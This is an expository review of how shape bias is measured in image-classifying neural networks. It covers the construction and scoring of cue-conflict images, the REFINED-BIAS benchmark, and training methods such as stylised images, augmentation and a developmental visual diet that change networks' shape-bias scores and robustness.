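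This seems to conflict with the 2018 study's filled silhouettes, which also had white backgrounds but which the networks still classified mainly by texture. The difference probably comes from how each group confined the texture to the object. Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes from texture photographs, which keeps the outline but loses every inner contour, such as the cat's eyes or the line of its foreleg. If the photograph shows a crowd of bottles, the silhouette may also contain an entire bottle. Wolff and Wolff, like Tartaglini and colleagues, instead ran style transfer first and then whitened the background, which preserves the inner contours. Only this second method keeps most of what Geirhos and colleagues meant by shape.

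The background effect also occurs in networks other than ResNet-50. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks with and without the background texture, using a version of the score that corrects for accuracy on shape. Removing the texture raised the scores substantially and consistently. They reason that a measure of how well a network represents shape should not change much when only the background changes. A measure of preference may still change, because preference depends on how strong each cue is. Given this result, the score can't be treated as a fixed property of a network, and scores from images made in different ways can't be compared.

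The background does not explain the whole gap between networks and people, because people chose shape in the same texture-covered pictures. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have more trouble than people do separating an object from its surroundings. If so, the original images partly test that ability, rather than a preference between shape and texture once the viewer has found both.

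### Texture as a VGG network defines it

The method involves some circularity. In a style-transfer image, "texture" means whatever VGG-19's feature correlations capture, and "shape" means whatever conv4_2 retains. The optimisation stops when the image's feature correlations in VGG-19 nearly match those of the elephant texture, whether or not a person would see an elephant's hide. Researchers then show the images to VGG-16, a close relative, and to other convolutional networks trained on the same photographs. These networks may recognise the transferred texture easily because it was generated using a similar network.

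The worry has some basis, because Gatys and colleagues noticed low-level noise in their finished pictures that seemed to resemble the filters of the network's own units. A related network may respond to noise that people can overlook. VGG-16 also had the lowest shape-bias score of the four networks in 2018, as expected if similarity to VGG-19 mattered. But ResNet-50, which has a different design, scored only five points higher, so this similarity can't explain much of the result.

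Kim and colleagues tested whether content and style in style transfer match shape and texture in the ordinary sense. For many ImageNet-trained networks, they compared the accuracy for each class on cue-conflict images and on images containing only shape. If content stood for shape in general, classes whose shapes were easy to recognise in the cue-conflict images should also have been easy to recognise as silhouettes and edge drawings. The accuracies matched mainly for the edge drawings, which suggests that style transfer preserves local contours better than global shape. Accuracy on the transferred textures was also related to accuracy on the shape images, a sign that the textures contained some shape information. These correlations are rough because the 2018 set has only 16 classes, but they are consistent with the large patches in the upper layers of VGG-19.

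The networks also preferred texture in the filled silhouettes, which are made without a network, so the preference is not purely a product of VGG features. It was weaker there, but the silhouettes also lack background texture and inner contours, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

An alternative to style transfer is to make separate images for shape and texture. Kim and colleagues did this, defining each cue by human judgement. They used ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. People inspected every image. This method avoids the circularity and the problem of one cue hiding the other. But each image contains only one cue, so the cues no longer conflict, and researchers have to measure how well a network uses each cue alone and infer its preference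 from the difference.

### Image editors that follow instructions

Current image generators can make cue-conflict images from a written request. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used two of Google's Gemini image models to build a set of 90 objects for studying how vision-language models and people learn new names. Some of the objects combine one thing's shape with another's texture, such as a lion with a bird's feathers. They also prompted an image editor to give objects a new surface, such as slime, without changing their shape, then blended the original and edited pictures in 20 steps. Blending gives fine control over the strength of the new texture, but the middle steps are mixtures of two pictures rather than pictures of a half-slimy object.

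This kind of editor changes the texture of the object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, which removes the background problem. The texture can also follow the surface around a leg or a belly, as real fur does. However, the editor may not preserve the object's shape. Adding feathers to a lion, for example, is likely to alter its outline. Tür and colleagues filtered their images with two automated checks, but when they inspected 100 of the more complex edits by hand, 18% were still noisy or otherwise unsuitable. That sample included changes to background, style and parts as well as texture, so the failure rate for texture alone could be higher or lower.

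*TexEditor* (2026) treats the drift in shape as a general limitation of text-driven texture editors and tries to reduce it through training. It uses Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render pairs of scenes with identical geometry and different surfaces, and trains an editor on these pairs. It then applies reinforcement learning with a reward for preserving structure. For cue-conflict images, the training pairs may be more useful than the editor, because changing an object's surface in the renderer leaves its geometry exactly the same and there is no need to check for drift. Cutler and colleagues made their elephant with butterfly texture from 3D models of this kind. This approach requires a good model of every object, and the rendered pictures may differ from the photographs a network was trained on.

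Image editors don't remove the circularity either. In an image made by Gemini, the feathers look however that model has learned to draw them in response to the word "feathers". Doshi and colleagues made a different kind of shape test with a diffusion model (a generator that forms pictures by gradually removing noise), and they acknowledge that what the model had learned limited which images they could produce. Tür and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on pictures that came from other Gemini models. If these models learned similar representations of feathers, that could help Gemini 2.5 Flash, just as shared features could help VGG-16 with textures from VGG-19.

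## Checking the images and scoring the answers

A finished set of cue-conflict images does not by itself give a shape-bias score. Someone still has to check that viewers can recognise both cues, turn each network's output into a class and decide which answers count. Each of these choices can change the result. A careful test follows these steps:

1. Show the finished images to people and networks, and confirm that they can recognise each cue.
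2. Balance the cues by removing or remaking images in which one cue hides the other.
3. Map each output to one of the classes in the test.
4. Count the shape answers, the texture answers and all the others.
5. Report the shape-bias score with the cue accuracy and an interval for each.

Geirhos and colleagues mapped and counted the answers in 2018, and their plots include the share that matched either cue. But they checked recognition on the source photographs, not on the style-transferred images.

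### Can viewers recognise both cues?

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Of the 1,200 original images with a real conflict, all the models answered wrongly on only six, which they take as a good sign for the quality of the set. This is a lenient test, because an answer counts as right if it matches either the shape or the texture. A random guess among the 16 classes is therefore right one time in eight, and 19 independent guessers would all fail on only about 95 of the images. Six is far below 95, so nearly every image contains something recognisable, though the result doesn't show that both cues are recognisable in the same image.

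Kim and colleagues' 22 raters, for example, named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. The researchers also measured how far the raters agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If they used the 16 classes about equally often, chance agreement is one in sixteen, and observed agreement (the share of rater pairs who gave an image the same label) was about 74% for shape and 34% for texture. Agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct, but with this much disagreement, some of the texture labels must be wrong.

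This imbalance raises the shape-bias score even for a viewer with no preference. A viewer who recognises the shape in 78% of the images and the texture in 42%, independently, would recognise only the shape in 45%, only the texture in 9% and both in 33%. If they picked at random when they recognised both, they would give shape answers to about 62% of the images and texture answers to 26%, for a shape-bias score of 71%. The neutral point for people on these images is therefore nearer 71% than 50%. People scored 95.9%, which is well above 71%, so they do prefer shape.

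Networks are harder to check, because an ordinary classifier can't follow an instruction to name both cues, but one can look at its second choice. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the top two answers from the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT 7B included both the shape class and the texture class in only 17.7% of cases. The model put nearly all its confidence in one answer, though, so it may have recognised a missing second cue and then discarded it.

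A recognition check also fails to detect when one cue contains parts of the other, such as when bottle necks are visible in a texture of bottles. Kim and colleagues traced in white the contours they could still see inside supposed textures. Balancing doesn't fix this, since the necks remain when the texture is made fainter or stronger.

### Turning outputs into classes

The 16 classes cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the research group behind the original images has used three rules for turning a network's confidence in those labels into a single class. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used the class of the label with the highest confidence among the 227. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) used the class with the highest total confidence across its labels. These two rules can give different answers. If a network gives 20% to "tabby cat"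 and 3% to each of ten breeds of dog, the earlier rule gives "cat" and the later one "dog".

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, averaged the confidences within each class and argued that this is the optimal rule. For a class C made up of |C| labels,

confidence in C ∝ (1/|C|) × Σ confidence in each label

Dividing each class's total by its number of labels is meant to correct for how common the class was in training. ImageNet has so many breeds of dog that a network trained on it learns a much higher prior probability for dogs than for elephants, but all 16 classes are equally common in the test.

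This holds if the network's confidences are accurate probabilities and the picture shows one object of the kind it was trained on. A cat with elephant skin breaks the second condition, so averaging is a sensible convention here rather than the correct method. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues decided against retraining the network's final layer on the 16 classes instead, because that involves many choices that could bias the result.

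Models that work with language need different scoring rules. CLIP, which compares pictures with written descriptions, chooses the class whose description fits best, so the wording can affect the score. In Gavrikov and colleagues' comparison, one large CLIP-style model scored 65.6% when averaged over 80 phrasings and 62.5% with the bare class name. The difference was under two percentage points for the other models.

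The researchers gave vision-language models the 16 classes as options A to P and asked which best described the image. Some models replied with a class name or a sentence instead of a letter. The researchers extracted the answer where simple processing allowed it and otherwise counted the reply as wrong.

Gavrikov and colleagues also asked the models for short captions. A separate program turned each caption and class name into a list of numbers and chose the class whose list was closest to the caption's. It always chose a class, even for the captions that mentioned none of the 16, which made up about 32% on average. Leaving those captions out raised the shape-bias score of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, from 53.6% to 62.9%, and its cue accuracy from 52.7% to 93.1%. The main results include them, because otherwise each model's score would have come from a different subset of images. That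 is reasonable for comparing models, but GPT-4V's caption score therefore partly reflects how the program handles captions that mention none of the classes.

### The score, the cue accuracy and the interval

With S shape answers and T texture answers to N images, the two measures are

shape-bias score = S / (S + T)

cue accuracy = (S + T) / N

If a network sees 1,280 images, all with a real conflict, and gives 200 shape answers, 700 texture answers and 380 others, its shape-bias score is 200/900, or 22.2%, and its cue accuracy is 900/1,280, or 70.3%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images that it answered by shape, 15.6%. Gavrikov and colleagues report similar results for a real ResNet-50, with a score of 22.3% and a cue accuracy of 67.3% on 1,200 images. These percentages work out at 180 shape answers, 628 texture answers and 392 others.

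Most of the 380 other answers are wrong classes, but they can also include missing answers. Human observers sometimes fail to click in time, which happened in about 2% of trials in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. GPT-4V refused to answer 131 of 1,280 questions. All of these failures lower the cue accuracy but are left out of the shape-bias score.

Guessing affects the score. If all 380 wrong answers were random guesses among 16 classes, the network must have guessed about 434 times, and about 27 of those guesses would have matched the shape class and another 27 the texture class. Removing those 54 guesses lowers the score from 22.2% to 20.4%. Guessing moves every score towards 50%, and the effect is largest for the networks that recognise the fewest images.

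The usual formula for a percentage gives a 95% interval of 2.7 points either side of the 22.2% score and 2.5 points either side of the cue accuracy. The formula treats the 900 answers as independent, but they wouldn't be if the images shared sources as the original ones do. In the worst case, every image with a given texture gets the same kind of answer, so there are in effect only 48 observations, one per texture, and the score's interval grows to about 12 points either side. The correct interval for the score is somewhere between these two. A practical way to estimate it is to draw the photographs and textures at random with replacement, recompute the score from the images they produced, repeat this a few thousand times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

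### Why the score needs the cue accuracy beside it

Kim and colleagues compare two networks. One identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while the other identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape-bias score of 80%, because 8/10 and 80/100 are equal. But the first network recognises almost nothing, since its cue accuracy (shape and texture combined) is 10%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among 16 classes.

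The same arithmetic explains how shrinking an object to a quarter of its size could raise ResNet-50's score even though the network gave fewer shape answers. Blurring, which removes fine texture, also raises the score. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred a large CLIP-style model's test images, and its score rose steadily from 60% as the blur increased. They also measured error consistency, which is how far a network and people make mistakes on the same images, beyond what chance would produce. Error consistency improved at first and then began to fall while the shape-bias score kept rising, so past that point a higher score no longer meant more human-like behaviour.

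The images are still worth using, but this is a good reason to report the cue accuracy along with the score. Together, the two measures distinguish the two imaginary networks.

### Averaging over images or over classes

The formula above pools all the answers. A researcher can also compute a score for each class and then take the mean or the median. The results can differ a great deal, as an invented example with three shape classes shows:

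| Shape class | Shape answers | Texture answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Cat | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Bird | 6 | 54 | 10% |

Pooling the answers from all three classes gives 25 shape answers out of 120, or 20.8%. The mean of the three class scores is 40%, and the median is 20%. The mean is higher because it gives the ten bottle answers the same weight as the sixty bird answers. The network answered "neither" to most of the bottle images, so the class it recognised worst has the largest effect on the mean.

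Pooling, by contrast, gives most weight to the classes whose images happen to be easy. Class averages also depend on how the researcher groups the images. Grouping by texture class instead of shape class can change the mean and median of the class scores but doesn't change the pooled score.

Geirhos and colleagues displayed the 2021 results as box plots of the class scores. The line in each box normally marks the median, so a number read off the plot may not match the same network's score pooled across classes. These two figures can differ enough that a gap of a few points between papers may come from the averaging alone. If papers published the number of shape, texture and other answers for each class, readers could compute whichever score they need.

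### Sixteen labels or a thousand

Kim and colleagues also object to ignoring labels outside the test's 16 classes. In their example, a network's three most confident labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. "Rabbit" is not among the 16 classes, so the scorer skips it and records "cat". If the image has a cat's outline, this counts as a shape answer, even though the network's top label was "rabbit".

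They report that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, choosing from all 1,000 labels as in normal use, gave the shape class for 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture class for 21%. For the other three-quarters, the answer matched neither, so the networks mostly failed to recognise either object.

With the restricted labels, they report averages of 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which are hard to reconcile with their own results for individual networks. A split of 20 to 30 would mean a shape-bias score of 40%, but their restricted scores for 14 convolutional networks average only 19.5%. With all labels, the same networks average 17.1%. Restricting the labels greatly increases the number of answers that count but raises the average score by only about 2.4 points. Some convolutional networks change more. AlexNet rises from 20.0% to 26.4%, and Inception V3 falls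 from 55.8% to 50.4%.

Restricting a network to 16 labels makes sense when comparing it with people, because they had only 16 icons to click. A person who saw a rabbit would also have had to choose something else, perhaps the cat. The restriction is a distortion if the question is how the network would label the picture in use, so a test of that should keep all the labels.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' separate shape and texture images are part of REFINED-BIAS, a replacement benchmark that also uses a different score. It has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 classes. Ten are shape classes, such as hourglass and clock, and ten are texture classes, such as strawberry and cheetah.

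A program makes a shape image by cutting the object out of its background, blurring the inside to suppress the surface pattern, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It makes a texture image by cutting patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranging them to remove any larger structure. The researchers' conclusions stayed the same when they repeated their main tests without the final human inspection.

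Viewers recognise these images much better than the originals. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80 respectively. The convolutional networks averaged 46% accuracy for shape and 63% for texture over all labels.

The new score is the reciprocal of the correct label's rank. Suppose a network receives the outline of an hourglass, and its most confident labels are, in order, "vase", "goblet" and "hourglass". The correct label ranks third, so the image scores 1/3. If it had ranked hundredth, the image would score 1/100. Ordinary accuracy counts only the top label, so it would give zero in both cases.

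The average of these values over all the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and texture sensitivity works in the same way. This kind of average is known as the mean reciprocal rank. If three shape images have ranks 3, 1 and 50, the shape sensitivity is (0.333 + 1 + 0.02)/3, or 0.45. If three texture images have ranks 1, 2 and 10, the texture sensitivity is 0.53. Shape preference is then

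shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

which comes to 0.46. This is a ratio again, and it hides weak recognition just as the old score does. The improvement comes from publishing the two sensitivities beside it.

### Earlier conclusions that change

The new benchmark disagrees with the original images on several questions:

| Question | Original images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
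| Does a standard ResNet-50 prefer texture? | Yes, by 78% to 22% | No, the two are about equal |
| Does adversarial training raise shape preference? | Yes, strongly | No clear effect |
| Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, are those with more shape preference more accurate on ImageNet? | No, less accurate | Yes |
| Does storing a network's weights less precisely raise shape preference? | Yes | No, it lowers it |

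Adversarial training means training on images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes.

The last row gives the best reason to measure shape and texture sensitivity separately. Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, which lowers their accuracy. The shape-bias score rose on the original images, which would suggest that the networks had become more human-like, but sensitivity to both shape and texture fell on the new images.

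The third row concerns a long-running dispute over how shape bias relates to accuracy. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) reports that, across 624 networks trained on ImageNet, those with higher shape-bias scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.45. Kim and colleagues found the same on the original images when they compared different designs trained in the same way. When they kept the design fixed and varied the training, networks with higher shape-bias scores tended to be less accurate. On REFINED-BIAS, stronger shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. They take this consistency as evidence that their benchmark is more reliable, but the evidence is weak because the relationship could really differ between the two comparisons.

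The main validation of REFINED-BIAS has a similar weakness. The researchers took 31 ResNet-50s trained with various additional methods and predicted that, compared with the standard ResNet-50, four groups would show a stronger shape preference and the adversarially trained group would show no change. Results on REFINED-BIAS matched all five predictions, while results on the original images matched only one.

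One of the original images' failures rests on only three networks, too few to mean much. These networks were trained specifically to favour shape, and all three scored above the standard network's 22.2% on the original images, at 22.9%, 31.3% and 36.6%. The change was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The prediction about adversarial training is also open to doubt. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that the more strongly they trained a network in this way, the higher its shape-bias score. Training against tiny changes could plausibly make a network rely less on fine surface detail, in which case the difference found with the original images would be real.

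The BagNets provide a more convincing check. They can't combine information from distant parts of an image, so a valid measure of shape should give them low values, and REFINED-BIAS does. Their shape sensitivity is 0.05 with 9-pixel patches, 0.10 with 17-pixel patches and 0.24 with 33-pixel patches, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50. Their texture sensitivity is 0.72 to 0.80, compared with 0.57 for ResNet-50. So the two sensitivities seem to measure different abilities.

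### Is it still a test of conflict?

The cues in REFINED-BIAS never compete, and how well a network recognises each cue alone does not determine which one it follows when they do. Kim and colleagues maintain that the benchmark still measures preference, and more precisely, because a failure to recognise one cue can no longer be mistaken for a preference for the other. But a network that named every hourglass outline and every patch of strawberry would have a shape preference of exactly 0.5, which counts as neutral, even if it answered "strawberry" whenever it saw an hourglass with a strawberry's surface.

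REFINED-BIAS measures something closer to the 2018 experiments without a cue conflict. Those experiments suffered from domain shift, and the higher accuracies in REFINED-BIAS suggest that this problem is now smaller. It probably still affects the two cues unequally, since white lines on black look less like a photograph than patches cut from a photograph do.

The ratio also depends on the choice of classes, because it compares the network's performance on different objects. The shape images show hourglasses, for example, and the texture images show strawberries. Replacing a few of the shape classes with harder ones would lower every network's shape preference, even if the networks stayed the same. A value of 0.5 is therefore not a natural balance point, and the finding that ResNet-50 has no preference applies to these 20 classes. Comparisons between networks are less affected, because all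 the networks are tested on the same classes.

Kim and colleagues tested ambiguous classes, which neither cue clearly dominates. With these classes, none of the four groups that should have gained shape preference differed significantly from the standard network. The adversarially trained group did differ significantly, although it should not have changed. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. Their findings may therefore not extend to objects such as cats, which people and networks can recognise by either cue, even though such objects are what make the question of preference interesting.

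A researcher could combine the two kinds of test by first showing a network each shape and each texture separately, then making cue-conflict images only from pairs in which it recognises both about equally well. If the network then gave a texture answer, the reason could not be that it was unable to recognise the shape by itself. The researcher would still have to check that both cues remained recognisable in the combined image. Each network would also get its own set of images, which would make scores harder to compare.

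## How training changes the score

Most experiments on training use a single architecture, usually ResNet-50, and change only the training images, so that architecture can't explain differences in shape-bias scores. Such changes have moved ResNet-50's score from about 20% to about 90%, so it doesn't necessarily classify by texture. The evidence is mixed on whether a higher score also makes it a better network.

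### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks can classify ImageNet photographs without learning much about shape, because textures already predict the labels. They built Stylized-ImageNet to remove that shortcut. They gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the photograph's original label. One lemur may have the brushwork of a seascape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer helps to identify a lemur.

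After 60 passes through these images, ResNet-50's shape-bias score was 81%, compared with 22% for the standard version. AlexNet and VGG-16 also became more biased towards shape. The researchers then used both datasets to test networks, including BagNets, which can't use anything larger than a small patch. The figures are top-5 accuracies, and the arrows run from the training images to the test images.

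| Network | ImageNet → ImageNet | ImageNet → Stylized | Stylized → Stylized | Stylized → ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

ResNet-50 scored only 16.4% on stylised images after training on ordinary photographs, but 82.6% on ordinary photographs after training on stylised images. Some of the 82.6% could come from earlier training, because all the networks trained on stylised images started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The earlier training probably explains little of it, though, since the smallest BagNet started the same way and its ImageNet score still fell from 70.0% to 10.9% after training on stylised images.

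The BagNets tested whether stylisation had removed the useful local cues. It mostly had at the scale of 9-pixel patches, where accuracy on stylised images was only 10.0%. With 33-pixel patches, accuracy was still 48.9%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A patch that size can hold a small part of an object, such as an eye or a beak, and stylisation often leaves the part's contours intact. Stylized-ImageNet therefore discourages the use of texture without forcing a network to use global shape, so some of the rise to 81% may come from local shape.

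### Cropping, blur, noise and colour

Training on paintings is an artificial remedy for texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* looks for the causes of that bias in ordinary training. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first asked whether networks find shape harder to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones in Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form the outline of another. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet.

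One suspect was random cropping. In standard training, the network doesn't see the whole photograph but a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of it, enlarged to full size. A small crop from a dog's flank contains fur and no outline. When the researchers always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other networks gained between 4.6 and 9.3 points. The price was accuracy on ImageNet, which fell from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50. (This and the other ImageNet accuracies below are top-1, meaning that only the network's first answer counts.)

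They next distorted half of the training images, one kind of distortion at a time. Random noise raised the score to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating the images by quarter turns or masking out a square made little difference. Noise and blur presumably raise the score because they damage fine texture more than outlines.

The effects add up. In this table each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

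| Change to training | Shape-bias score | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Each distortion on 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
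| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Cue accuracy (shape and texture answers together) hardly changed, from 60.1% in the first row to 61.6% in the last. The network recognised one of the two cues about as often as before but gave the shape answer more often, as expected from a change of preference. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. The first two changes did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, and the larger crops reduced it the most.

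Hermann and colleagues also varied the training objective, the task that the network learns to perform. They trained ResNet-50 on several objectives that need no labels, froze its convolutional layers, and trained a classifier on top with the usual ImageNet labels. When the objective was to identify how a photograph had been rotated, the score was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained with labels throughout. The score was higher mostly because the network was worse at recognising textures. Texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

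SimCLR, another such method, trains a network to give similar activations to differently cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of the same photograph. A network trained this way scored 37.0%. A network trained with labels on images distorted in the same ways scored 40.4%, so the distortions probably mattered more than the objective. That score was nearly double the ordinary network's, and the network's ImageNet accuracy was also slightly higher, at 76.3% compared with 75.8%.

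Changing the architecture had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 that used attention between neighbouring positions instead of convolution scored 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Higher learning rates, which make the weights move further at each training step, also gave higher scores.

### A developmental visual diet

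Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, change the training images on a schedule. Newborns see a blurred world with weak contrast and little colour, and their sight improves over years. The researchers collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and turned them into three filters, which weaken as the network's simulated age increases.

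The first filter is a blur whose width in pixels, σ, depends on visual acuity:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × image width / (100 × acuity)

In a 224-pixel image, 20/600 vision gives a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 pixels for normal 20/20 vision. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with 20/20 vision sees from 600 feet.

The second filter imitates poor sensitivity to contrast. It splits the image into waves of different widths and directions and deletes those weaker than a threshold:

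threshold = β × strongest wave × (1 − contrast sensitivity)

Contrast sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how severe the filter is at birth. The researchers tried several values of β, including 0.0001. With that value and a sensitivity of 0, the filter deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The threshold falls as sensitivity improves, and the researchers also divide it by a number that grows with age. The third filter mixes the colour image with a grey copy, starting with only the grey copy.

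Lu and colleagues trained three main versions for 300 passes each. The simulated age advances by one month per pass in DVD-S, two in DVD-B and four in DVD-P, so DVD-S spends the longest with poor vision. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, the results for ResNet-50 were:

| Training | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34% | 63.0% |
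| DVD-P | 70% | 65.0% |
| DVD-B | 83% | about 59% |
| DVD-S | 90% | not given in the text |

These scores are medians over the 16 classes, so they aren't directly comparable with the pooled scores of Geirhos and Hermann. The gap between standard and DVD training is much too large for that difference to explain. The DVD-B schedule also raised the score in eight other architectures, including vision transformers. DVD-P is the most useful result, because it doubled the score and slightly improved accuracy.

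Two controls help explain the effect. In the first, the researchers kept the same filter settings but shuffled their order. The network trained in the natural order gave more shape answers, particularly in the middle and later parts of training, so the order contributes to the effect beyond the variety of distortions. In the second, training with contrast alone gave a score of 73%, blur alone 41%, and all three filters together 85%. Contrast therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the rise, although each figure comes from a single trained network.

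This is surprising given the expectation in earlier work on infant-like training that blur is what matters. The reason may be that blur removes all fine detail, including sharp edges, whereas the contrast filter removes whatever is weak, which often includes fine texture but usually not an object's main outlines.

The network began to prefer shape early in training, at a simulated age of about 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who show a shape bias by about age two. The comparison is loose because the researchers chose how many months each training pass represents.

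They also tested the networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a village, form the shape of something else, such as a cat. The standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them, a network trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and DVD-S in 36.2%. The stylised network's high score on cue-conflict images evidently did not mean it could reliably recognise shapes that a viewer can see only by taking in the whole picture. DVD-S missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes despite its near-human shape-bias score.

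### Keeping only the strongest activations

The score can also change without any training. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in each channel, for example the top 10% or 20% of positions, and set the rest to zero. Doing this to trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks raised their scores to about the level of the vision transformers in the same comparison. When they reconstructed images from each group of activations, the strong ones produced the layout of the scene and the weak ones produced local texture.

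Deleting most of a network's activations can also make it recognise fewer images, so these scores should be read alongside cue accuracy. The results with retraining are easier to interpret. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ten ImageNet classes, with and without the restriction. Keeping only the top 20% of activations raised accuracy on stylised test images from 49.3% to 55.4%, and on ordinary ones from 87.8% to 89.4%. A second set of ten classes gave similar gains.

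*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds a stage that teaches the network shape before SimCLR-style training begins. The resulting network was the only one in the paper's comparison to score above 50%.

### Does a preference for shape make a network better?

The full title of the 2018 paper says that increasing shape bias "improves accuracy and robustness". Geirhos and colleagues supported this with four versions of ResNet-50. They measured the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, how well they found and boxed objects in the Pascal VOC photographs, and their error on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow.

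| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Pascal detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The gains in accuracy and detection are in the last row, and the largest gain in robustness is in the third. But the network with the 81% shape-bias score is in the second row, and it is no better than the standard network in any column. Its error was lower than the standard network's under some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8), and higher under others, such as defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7). The benefits appear only when training includes both kinds of image, so they could come from the greater variety of images.

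ImageNet accuracy also improves by only 0.59 percentage points, and extra training alone could account for so small a difference. The network in the last row started from ImageNet weights and trained for 45 passes through the combined images, then another 60 through ImageNet. The standard network had none of this additional training.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They turned photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into edge drawings, which contain outlines but almost no texture. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on ordinary photographs together with edge drawings, stylised photographs or combinations of the two. If a preference for shape made networks robust, edge drawings should have helped as much as stylised images did. The table gives the networks' accuracy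 on corrupted photographs and their classifications of 100 cue-conflict images, from which the scores are calculated.

| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
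| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Adding edge drawings to the training data quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less robust. Adding the blended images made it most robust, with fewer shape answers than any other addition. Stylising with other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as stylising with paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it varies the appearance of the training images, and that the preference for shape is a by-product.

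The paper describes the edge-trained network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. This is true of the number of shape answers (46 against 34) but not of the usual score (75% against 94%). The claim has some further support from a test on photographs cut into a four-by-four grid and shuffled. The edge-trained network lost more accuracy, which suggests that it depended more on the arrangement of parts. The paper's main conclusion holds on either measure, since the most robust network ranks second from bottom on both.

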